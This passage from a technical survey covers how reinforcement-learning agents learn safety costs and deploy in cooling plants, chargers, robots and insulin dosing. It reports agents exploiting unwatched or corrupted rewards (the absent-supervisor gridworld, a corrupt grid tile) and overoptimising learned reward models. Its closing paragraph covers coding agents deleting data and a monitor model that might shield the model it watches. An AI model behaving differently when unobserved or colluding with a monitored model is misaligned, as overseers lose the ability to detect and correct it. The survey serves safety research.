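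This reasoning depends on knowing the reward. If the expert took the upper bridge for the view, the agent would infer a danger that doesn't exist. The expert must also sometimes have something to gain from the dangerous route. Otherwise, the expert's avoiding it is no evidence that it is dangerous.

Anwar and colleagues alternate between training a policy under the current constraints and tightening the constraints where this policy goes but the expert does not. Two simulated robots learned to stay out of a forbidden region and reached the expert's level. An imitation method did equally well there, but when the researchers transferred its learned constraints to two other robots, the constraints forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. Matching the expert is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the constraint. Anwar and colleagues assume that each action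 has a predictable result and that the cost limit is zero.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use demonstrations without inferring a cost function. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is the logarithm of the estimated probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives −2.3. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one.

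People controlled the robots by keyboard and recorded 40 trajectories per task, all without a violation. The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets. VICRL is an established method that infers constraints from demonstrations.

| Task | Human | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 11.4 (0) | 27.5 (49) | 21.9 (63) | 5.3 (34) |
| Point Circle 2 | 24.3 (0) | 58.8 (392) | 26.3 (5) | 27.1 (29) |
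| Car Button 1 | 14.1 (0) | 19.5 (299) | −14.1 (35) | −3.8 (70) |
| Car Push 2 | 7.5 (0) | 1.5 (245) | −9.1 (56) | −0.6 (57) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the unconstrained agent, but the cost never came close to zero. The human also earned more reward on three of the four tasks. The classifier cannot distinguish states that people avoided because they were dangerous from states they had no reason to visit, so SafeQIL penalizes both. The agent also trains by acting in the environment, so it can still act unsafely while learning, even if the demonstrations are safe.

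### Records that contain no violations

Operators often stop a machine before anything goes wrong, which leaves a log without unsafe examples. For example, an operator might halt a robot whose momentum would otherwise have carried it into a wall. The log ends without a collision, so an agent trained on it may treat the last recorded state as harmless.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* supplies the missing knowledge in words. Its method, PROCO, works as follows.

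1. A language model receives a description of the task and the safety constraint and writes a cost function. Its instructions are to make this function stricter than the constraint, so that states near a violation also count as unsafe.
2. PROCO tests the function on up to 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should flag. It also checks that the function flags a reasonable share of the safe log. If either check fails, the language model tries again.
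3. PROCO learns a dynamics model from the log and simulates short continuations of recorded states, with some random noise in the actions. It keeps those that end in a predicted violation.
4. Working backwards from these, it estimates which recorded states lead to a violation whatever the agent does next.

The stricter function shortens the simulations because a robot heading for a wall reaches the unsafe zone sooner. The dynamics model's errors build up with every simulated step, so shorter simulations accumulate less error.

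The researchers added PROCO to three existing methods and trained them on the safe logs of 17 tasks. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode. One of the methods, FISOR, was safe on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO. The other two improved from 1 to 12 and from 2 to 8. The safer policies earned much less reward. FISOR's average fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards in the data. Policies were less safe when the researchers left out the checks or the instruction to be strict.

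PROCO reintroduces a closed-form cost, but a language model writes it instead of an engineer. This works for a robot whose recorded state includes its distance to the wall, but it would not work for the tomato-picking robot, which cannot sense bruises. The checks also use unsafe samples, so the method still relies on some past violations.

### What each substitute asks of people

Labelling whole runs is tedious but requires little skill. At 30 seconds to watch and label each run, a person would need about 33 hours to provide the roughly 4,000 labels that RLSF requested on its more demanding whole-run tasks. The 7.9 million single-step labels for Point Goal would take about 2,200 hours at one per second, which is more than a working year. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories on its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. People could label these without first agreeing on a numerical limit,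 but they would have to apply the same unstated limit every time.

In the version by Li and colleagues, comparisons take more work per pair than labelling alone, because annotators give two safety labels as well as a preference. Safe RLHF also asks for a judgement about helpfulness. Annotators can read a harmful response without anyone acting on it, but in a live plant a bad run has to happen before anyone can label it.

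Forty demonstrations take far less time than thousands of labels, but the demonstrator must be able to do the task well without any violations. Chirra and colleagues note that this can be difficult in robotic manipulation because a person's body is shaped differently from a robot's. A written description takes the least time but requires the most foresight, because its author has to anticipate what could go wrong. The facility managers in Luo and colleagues' cooling study struggled to list their rules beforehand, so they would probably find it easier to label last month's records than to write the description that PROCO needs.

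## What happens when the recorded cost differs from the real harm?

Most guarantees for safe learning assume that the recorded cost equals the real cost apart from random noise. The agent keeps the recorded cost within its limit, but this may not keep people safe. In the server room, the record can differ from the real temperature in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Effect of more readings |
|---|---|---|
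| Random noise | The sensor reads a little high or low at random | The average approaches the real cost |
| Bias | The sensor hangs in a cool spot | The average approaches the wrong number |
| Missing costs | The sensor transmits only some of the time | None for settings that never produce a reading |
| Delay | Warm air takes ten minutes to reach the sensor | The average approaches the cost of an earlier action |

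Confidence intervals account for noise. A constant bias is easy to correct once someone notices it, because the operator can shift the cost limit by the same amount. An error that varies with the action is more dangerous, because the agent chooses actions by their recorded costs.

Suppose two cooling units serve opposite ends of an aisle, and the only sensor is at the front. The cost is again the number of degrees above 26 °C, with a limit of 1. Power follows the cube rule, with one unit at full speed counting as 1.

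| Front fans | Back fans | Power | Recorded cost | Real cost at the hottest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.02 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.79 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

The agent rejects the second setting and chooses the third, which uses 23 per cent less power than the first. At that setting, the back of the aisle is at 30 °C. An agent that ignored power and minimised the recorded cost would make the same choice.

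### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this problem for rewards. In their model, each state s has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$, and the agent observes only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward of 1. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged wherever the sensor works.

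"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem that no agent can do well in every case if the corruption could take any form. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees it. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments and therefore behaves identically.

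Suppose the best policy earns 100 over 100 steps and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 70 in one environment earns 30 in its mirror image, so its regret there, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, is 70. No policy can guarantee a regret below 50 in both environments. In general, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

An agent might instead treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Everitt and colleagues show that this can fail almost completely, even if the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt and that high true rewards are common. The agent cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it may settle permanently in one of them. If 100 states might be corrupt, it can lose 99 per cent of the available reward.

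In another experiment, a standard algorithm, Q-learning, ran for a million steps on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and another displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Q-learning's observed reward averaged 0.92, while its true reward averaged less than 0.01.

### From rewards to costs

The model applies to costs with little change. It assigns rewards to states rather than state-action pairs, but a larger set of states can represent rewards for state-action pairs too. If corruption can turn any real cost into any recorded cost, a recorded cost of 0.3 is consistent with every real cost, so no number of readings can prove an action safe.

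A cost limit changes which errors matter. An overstated cost makes the agent too cautious, while an understated one causes a violation only if the recorded cost is within the limit and the real cost is above it. If an engineer can guarantee that readings are never more than 0.2 too low, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 keeps the real cost within 1. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar bound for rewards but rejected it because all their examples violate it. Such a bound is reasonable for a calibrated thermometer, but not if there is a hot spot that the thermometer can't detect.

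Quantilisation, the proposed remedy for agents with no other source of information, is less useful for costs. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. In a version of the grid with four good tiles, the best quantilising agent had an average true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning.

Suppose 20 fan settings each have a recorded cost of 0.5, but one of them has a real cost of 4. The average real cost of a random choice is 0.675, which is within a limit of 1 on expected cost. However, in the simplest version, the quantilising agent keeps its choice permanently, so one room in 20 would stay at 30 °C.

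### Reports from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the sensor fails there, the agent has no other evidence to check the reading against. Everitt and colleagues therefore study decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also receive reports about the rewards of other states.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a real cost of 0 or 1, and the agent receives false reports in at most one of them. In room A it receives a report that A costs 0, and in room B a report that B costs 1. Both reports could be correct, or A could really cost 1, or B could really cost 0. Now suppose that in each room the agent instead receives reports on both rooms, and both sets of reports give 0 for A and 1 for B. If either cost were wrong, the agent would have received a false report in both rooms, so it can conclude that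 both costs are correct.

An agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from one place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct and therefore match. This assumes that errors depend on where the agent observes from, which would not hold if, for example, five sensors had the same calibration fault and all reported the same wrong temperature.

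The same reasoning applies to costs, and it could let an agent learn that a state is harmful without entering it. But the proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has visited every state, and it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safe learning.

### Late and missing costs

A delay in recording costs can make the agent learn that a safe action is harmful and a harmful one is safe. Suppose warm air takes two steps to reach the sensor. The agent runs the fans slowly for one step and fast for the next two, and then records a cost of 2. The ordinary interaction loop stores that cost with the fast fans, although the slow fans caused it. If the delay is known, the agent can store each cost with the action from two steps earlier. It can instead include its last two actions in the state, but with five fan speeds this turns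 20 load levels into 500 states. If the delay varies, neither method is reliable.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner may complain about the wet floor hours later. To learn from the complaint, the robot has to work out which of its actions that day caused it. If the floor dries before the owner sees it, the owner won't complain, even though spilling the water was just as undesirable.

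A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, models feedback as hidden rather than late. It combines the usual environment with a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as switching on a sensor, and using it may carry a penalty. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The environment still generates a reward, and the agent's task is to maximise the true total, including the part it can't see.

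The agent must not treat a missing reading (⊥) as zero. In a three-state example by Parisi and colleagues, an agent that does so expects a total reward of 2 from a route that is actually worse than another route with a total of 0. Costs are never negative, so the same mistake makes every unmonitored action appear to have the lowest possible cost. Ignoring missing readings can also mislead the agent. Suppose the cost in some setting is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and the sensor transmits every reading of 0 but only a quarter of the readings of 2. The recorded costs then average 0.4, while the real average is 1.

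An agent may also have to do something that doesn't help with its task just to get a reading. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of walking to a button that turns the monitor on. This differs from the usual sparse-reward problem, where most rewards are zero but the agent sees all of them.

### Assuming the worst about unseen costs

Some rewards may never be observable, perhaps because no sensor covers part of a building. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call such problems unsolvable, since the agent can never learn whether the hidden action is the best or the worst. Their algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward for anything it has never observed. The equivalent for costs is to assume the highest possible cost. This may rule out a harmless action, but the agent could never have learned from experience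 that the action was harmless.

If the agent assumed the worst from the beginning, it might never look for rewards that it could observe with some effort. The algorithm therefore reserves some episodes for seeking out unseen rewards. After n attempts without a reading, it takes the highest plausible chance of getting one to be

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where β sets the confidence level. With β = 3, this is about 3 per cent after 100 attempts, so the agent gradually loses interest.

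Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with a treasure worth 1 and several cells with a hidden reward of −10. It learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure. An earlier algorithm kept returning to them because it never revised its random initial estimates of their value. The new algorithm did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 other test problems and about equally well on the rest.

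It also succeeded, though much more slowly, when the monitor revealed only 5 per cent of rewards while switched on. The bound on learning time is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so the bound is 20 times as large at 5 per cent as at 100 per cent.

The episodes reserved for exploration are the weak point for safety. They send the agent into the cells it knows least about, and the harm behind a reward of −10 occurs even if the reward is hidden from the agent. Assuming the worst about hidden rewards protects the final policy but not the learning process. The theory also requires a truthful monitor, which may hide the real reward but never reports a false one.

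### The absent supervisor

A small test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when a hidden penalty looks the same to an agent as no penalty. The agent moves on a grid, where it loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a tile with a penalty of 30, but the agent receives the penalty only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, always includes the penalty.

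*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports that without the supervisor, the short path has a recorded total reward of 47 but a real total of 17, while the long path scores 41 on both. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. They were maximising the only reward they received, so the fault was in how the reward was measured rather than in the learning.

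In a Mon-MDP, an unsupervised step would produce ⊥, which marks the reward as unobserved. The agent could then apply the penalty it had seen in supervised episodes, because the monitor does not change the real reward. In the gridworld, the unsupervised agent receives an ordinary reward with no sign that anything is missing, so a rule about unseen costs never applies.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent can observe when the supervisor is present. If it could not, the average penalty on the short path would be 15, for a total of 32, and the agent would choose the long path. Because the short path saves six steps, the supervisor would need to be present in more than 20 per cent of episodes for the agent to make that choice. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest randomised inspections. Researchers still use the environment, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes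 it in a set of tests for agents built on language models.

### Optimising against a learned cost

A cost model trained on labels or past readings adds its own errors, even if the data are correct. Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise, but a trained model makes the same error each time it scores the same action. Searching over more actions can therefore lower the predicted cost without lowering the real cost. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a real cost of 1.2, above the limit of 1, and the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted cost out of ten, that prediction is about 0.89 on average. If it picks from all 1,000, the prediction is about 0.55 on average.

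The same thing happens when developers train language models on human judgements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that, as training continues, the score from the learned reward model typically keeps rising while people's real preference for the responses levels off and may then fall. It cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a stronger reward model. Their result concerns rewards, but the harm predicted by a cost model trained on similar comparisons could likewise fall while real harm does not.

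Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, show how a learned reward model can fail outside the data it was trained on. A simulated robot watered plants in a room where it could observe rewards only in the left half. When both halves contained the same kind of plant, the reward model was about equally accurate in both, and the robot watered correctly throughout the room. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the robot received a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus but could not observe it. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

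To make the robot more careful, the method trains an ensemble of 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each update, it draws ten of these models and improves the policy under the one that gives it the lowest value. The test room had cacti in both halves and unfamiliar plants only in the unmonitored half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type 4.0 times per episode, more than it watered the ordinary plants on the monitored side. The policy trained with the ensemble cut this by about 80 per cent, to about 0.8 times per episode, and watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

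Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can show where data is lacking, but not where the recorded costs are wrong. If all 500 models learned from the sensor at the front of the server aisle, they would all predict a cost of about 0.3 for the setting that overheats the back of the aisle.

Pessimistic estimates also lead the agent to reject some safe actions. In the example with 1,000 unsafe actions, about 160 have a predicted cost within the limit. If the agent adds a margin of two standard deviations, or 0.4, to each prediction, only one or two still pass. But the same margin would reject about 84 per cent of safe actions with a real cost of 0.8.

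Another approach is to keep the policy close to the behaviour on which the cost model was trained. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the Safe RLHF objective as including a penalty for moving away from a reference language model. This penalty limits how far training can exploit the cost model's errors. Replacing the limit on average predicted cost with a high-confidence one protects against an unlucky sample of responses, but not against a cost model that misjudges them.

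Fresh labels can correct the model itself if they cover what the current policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgements not used in training. In a plant, measuring the real cost of a chosen action may require taking it. If each measurement corrected only one prediction, the agent in the example could take about 160 unsafe actions before the model stopped approving them. It would take fewer if the model also applied each correction to similar actions.

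## Which real safety problems fit this way of learning?

An agent can learn a safety cost from outcomes if the equipment records the cost promptly and accurately, a violation does little lasting damage, and a safe fallback can take over. Temperature in a cooling plant meets these conditions fairly well, and most of the field evidence comes from such plants. In some other applications, engineers can calculate the cost in advance, so the agent doesn't need to learn it. In others, the harm appears too late or too rarely for the agent to learn from it, or is never recorded.

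| Application | What the system records | Is a violation survivable? | Fallback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants | Temperature, within minutes, where there are sensors | Usually, if it is brief | The existing controller | Good fit |
| Robots handling objects | Contact force, almost at once | Yes, if the force is small | Stop or back away | Good fit below a written force limit |
| Vehicle charging | Transformer load, at once | Yes, if it is short and moderate | Reduce charging power | A formula makes learning unnecessary |
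| Power grids | Line loads and voltages, at once | Not if failures cascade | Protection systems | Use a physical model |
| Driving | Near misses at once, crashes rarely | Near misses yes, crashes often not | Braking, which is not always safe | Mixed |
| Insulin dosing | Glucose within minutes, complications after years | Mild lows yes, severe ones perhaps not | A clinician's dose | Mixed |
| Software agents | Deleted files and other actions, at once | Yes, if there is a copy | Ask the user first | Good fit for reversible actions |
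| Advice from language models | The text, but rarely its effect on people | Not always | Refusal, which can also do harm | Poor fit |
| Unprecedented catastrophes | Nothing until it is too late | No | None that anyone has tested | Not learnable from outcomes |

### Cooling plants in operation

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions with uncertain predictions, then picks the most efficient remaining action that meets the safety limits. In nine months, its improvement over past efficiency grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent.

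The data centre operators wrote the limits, and the system learned only to predict the effects of its actions. A local controller checked every action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could return to the old rules at any time, and a violation automatically moved the plant to a neutral state.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the system. Either way, the system learned from recorded outcomes how its actions affected temperature.

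Luo and colleagues' own trials, run with the building-controls company Trane, are better documented. For three months at each site, the agent and the existing rule-based controller ran the chiller plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The agent used 9 per cent less energy on the university campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. In the trial for which they give details, it met the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller did.

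Here too, people wrote the limits and the agent learned which actions would break them. Ten neural networks predicted the highest value that each reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, the agent kept an action only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where μ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation among the networks. With a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) on the chilled water, a prediction of 44.6 °F passes if σ is 0.3 but fails if σ is 0.6. About one decision in 20 was exploratory, and the agent chose it from the actions that had passed this test. It could therefore gather new data every day without deliberately going over a limit.

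Learning from outcomes helped when a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main pipe's sensor. The 45 °F limit applied to the main pipe, and the agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. If the main pipe's sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have taken the water over the real limit.

Zhan and colleagues ran their agent in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. They trained it on 15 to 20 months of logs from each room, so it did not experiment on live equipment. At first, the operator let it control only four cooling units per room. Conventional PID controllers, which adjust a unit according to the gap between the measured and desired temperature, ran the rest. After this worked, the agent controlled six units and then all of them. Over 2,000 hours, it reduced the ratio of the cooling units' energy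 use to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent and violated no limits.

The limit was 25 °C, the industry's usual target. Zhan and colleagues built it into the reward as a penalty for each temperature sensor, proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{T-25}\right)$$

where T is the reading. This is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. Because the penalty begins below the limit, an agent can learn to stay away from the limit even from logs with few violations.

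The result is good evidence that an agent can learn safe control from logs under familiar conditions, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if every hour were an independent test, 2,000 hours without a failure could not rule out a risk of 1 in 700 per hour. The choice of method also matters. On the researchers' small testbed, with a stricter limit of 22 °C, two other learning methods used less energy but let the aisle overheat.

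### Plants that engineers can simulate

Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which the agent learned in a physics-based simulator. The simulator solves differential equations to predict temperatures and energy use from the weather, server load and control settings. It can also generate conditions that have never occurred in the building. In the real data centre, the agent set only the supply airflow. It cut the energy use of the supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Engineers had fixed the permitted temperature range at 18 to 30 °C, and Meta does not name a backup controller.

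Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, consider simulators of server rooms too inaccurate for this purpose. One likely reason for the difference is that their agent coordinates up to 11 cooling units and must account for how each affects the aisles around it, while Meta's agent chooses a single kind of setting.

If the physical model is good enough, the plant may not need reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) proposes classical gradient-based optimisation for the liquid cooling of high-performance computers. It argues that gradient-based methods suit systems with smooth physics and that their calculations are easier to inspect.

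Other energy deployments also rely heavily on simulators. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a gas turbine controller built around a digital twin by the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy. It also describes cooling agents, trained on a digital twin, for sites of the telecommunications company TELUS. One field test in the review explicitly solved a CMDP with a Lagrangian method, but its experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours.

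An agent trained in a simulator still needs testing on real equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, plans to do this in stages. After simulation and a physical testbed, the agent would run in "shadow mode", where it receives live readings from a data centre but its decisions are only logged. Operators could check these decisions without any risk, but they could not observe the resulting safety costs because the plant would never carry the decisions out. They could observe those costs only in the last stage, when the agent would control non-critical equipment under supervision.

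*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments still lags behind the algorithms. It also cites controllers that performed worse in the field as conditions changed, which is a reason to keep measuring after a successful trial.

### Charging electric vehicles

A controller can calculate the load on a transformer by adding the power that goes to the cars to the power that other customers use, then subtracting any local solar power. If the transformer's limit is 42 kW and other customers take 30 kW after solar power, the cars can draw 12 kW in total. If an agent proposes 16 kW, the controller can scale every charger down to 75 per cent of its proposed power without first overloading the transformer to see what happens. A car may draw less than the charger offers but not more, so the main uncertainty is a sudden change in other demand.

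In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by measuring overloads and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. In a simulated district with 600 charging ports, the overload was 0.0017 kWh a day with the trained agent, compared with 3.59 kWh under a standard dispatcher. However, the researchers point out that no hardware would stop a poor early action from overloading a transformer. They include an optional limit, enforced at dispatch, that could provide this protection from the first day.

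The other constraint, that drivers leave with enough charge, fits learning from outcomes better. The agent cannot calculate whether they will because it doesn't know when they will leave or how full their batteries are. Any shortfall becomes known at departure, and it usually causes inconvenience rather than injury.

Lasting damage to the transformer fits this way of learning less well. Heat wears out the insulation over years, and engineering guides permit short, moderate overloads. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues do not model this ageing and call their recorded overload only a proxy for thermal stress. An agent that always stays within the recorded limit could still be more cautious than necessary, or could add to wear by running the transformer just below the limit for long periods.

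### Contact force on robots

When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, the force depends on slight misalignments and the stiffness of the parts, so engineers can rarely calculate it beforehand. A sensor can measure the force almost immediately, and slightly too much force usually does no damage. Far too much can break the robot or the part, so engineers must set an explicit force limit before learning begins.

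*SHaRe-RL* (2025) uses such a limit while a real industrial arm, the UR3e, learns to assemble a connector. The arm may command a large force while it moves freely, but the limit shrinks as soon as the sensor detects contact. In *ENPIRE* (2026), engineers instead restrict a robot's positions and movements. If the robot crosses a limit, the attempt fails and an automatic reset prepares the next one. Both systems learn within written limits, and neither has to discover by experiment how much force would break the equipment.

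Contact with people leaves less room for error. *ContactRL* (2025) limits a robot's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a limit of 0.5 joules could therefore move at up to 0.5 metres per second. The force still depends on what it hits. If the surface acts like a spring with stiffness k, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

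where v is the speed and m the mass. This is 100 newtons for a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and 200 newtons for a stiffness of 40,000. The robot can learn this difference from its force readings, while the energy limit restrains it before it has learned anything.

ContactRL completed its task in 87 per cent of 1,000 simulated episodes, more often than two constrained learning methods that received the same force readings. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends combining reliable force sensing with hard limits that apply while the robot is running.

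### How good is the backup controller?

In Luo and colleagues' trials, the backup was the controller that the agent had replaced. It took over automatically if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch to it by hand, and Trane had to switch the agent back on afterwards. This arrangement suits a building because temperatures change slowly enough that a backup can usually bring them back down even if it takes over five minutes late.

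A walking robot has only a fraction of a second to avoid a fall. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), simulated robots learn with a separate recovery policy that intervenes when they are in danger. The recovery policy reduced falls 21-fold for one robot, 2.8-fold for another and 2-fold for a third, even when the falls needed to train it are counted. But on a fourth robot, training with weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as training with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring how many falls a recovery policy prevents before relying on it in training.

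A controller that is already in use may also be a poor backup. In the simulated charging district, the standard dispatcher overloaded transformers on 77 per cent of days, so handing control back to the dispatcher during an overload could easily have prolonged the overload.

An agent that can choose its own fallback also has to learn when to use it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests this in a maze, where a policy can head for a goal or fall back to a safe square. When the reward for falling back was 0.1, the policy stopped falling back and made many errors. When the reward was 0.3 or more, it soon fell back every time. At first, the policy could reach the goal only about 20 per cent of the time. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, heading for the goal earns an average of 0.2, so falling back for 0.3 is the better choice until the policy improves.

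### Near misses and blood glucose

A car can record near misses on ordinary trips, while crashes are too rare and too harmful to serve as training data. An agent can therefore learn to avoid near misses as a proxy for crashes, but reducing near misses may not reduce crashes. Suppose a car has 90 near misses from following too closely and 10 at crossings, and that those at crossings are 50 times as likely to end in a crash. If a new policy reduces near misses from following too closely to 10 but raises those at crossings to 20, total near misses fall by 70 per cent while the risk of a crash rises by about 70 per cent.

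Some safety costs in driving can be calculated with a formula. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. On a wet road, it might slow only half as quickly and need 50 metres, so the formula is useful only if the car has a good estimate of the grip. Hao and colleagues use an emergency-braking problem whose best solution they can calculate exactly. Their learned policy met the limits in every state they evaluated and performed on average about 1 per cent worse than that solution.

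*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its driving method only in simulation and warns that simulated collision rates do not replace validation on real vehicles. Its theory also assumes that a safe fallback action is available, which may not hold on a busy motorway, where sudden braking may cause a crash.

Blood glucose is easier to learn from, because a meter measures it quickly and clinicians can treat mildly low glucose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to recommend insulin doses by having it interact with a patient model built from the hospital records of 12,981 people. The agent also learned from clinicians' past doses, which kept its doses within a reasonable range. The target glucose range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L,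 was a clinical standard and was not learned by the agent.

In a trial with 16 patients, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). The trial had no comparison group, so other parts of the patients' care may explain some of the improvement. The patient model's predictions were off by about 2.1 mmol/L on average. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at a safe 6.0 could actually be at the lower limit of 3.9, so a clinician has good reason to check the doses.

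Engineers can write a formula to score a glucose reading, but not one to predict the reading a dose will produce. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* gives every reading below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) a basic score of −1, so readings of 65 and 35 get the same score, although 35 is far more dangerous. Even a prompt and accurate measurement can become a poor safety cost if the formula doesn't reflect how severe the harm is.

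Short trials also miss the harm that matters most in diabetes, damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, because it can take years to appear. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* compared a machine-learning system with senior physicians in a five-day randomised trial of 149 adults. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients in the machine-learning group spent 76.4 per cent of the time with their glucose in the target range, against 73.6 per cent for the physicians' group. The system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians, but the trial was too short to measure its effect on long-term damage.

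An artificial pancreas doses insulin automatically, so a clinician has less opportunity to catch a bad dose before the patient receives it. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) say in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that concerns about safety and training efficiency have hindered clinical use.

### Deleted files and unrecorded harm

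A computer can log a file deletion immediately, and the file's owner can restore it if there is a copy. For many such actions, a written rule works even better than learning. For example, a system can block any command that would delete something outside a permitted folder before it runs.

Determining whether the user wanted the deletion is harder. Suppose an agent deletes 40 temporary files, one of which the user still needed. The log records all 40 deletions in the same way, so it doesn't show which one was a mistake. If the user doesn't notice the loss, the agent gets no complaint to learn from, as with the household robot's spilled water.

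Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, with protections against unintended actions such as deleting data. The company said that most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. A list of forbidden commands would miss many of these incidents, because the same command can be right for one user and wrong for another. In the same article, the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that a monitoring model might protect the model it watches by not flagging its failures. An agent that learned from such a monitor would wrongly receive a cost of zero for those failures.

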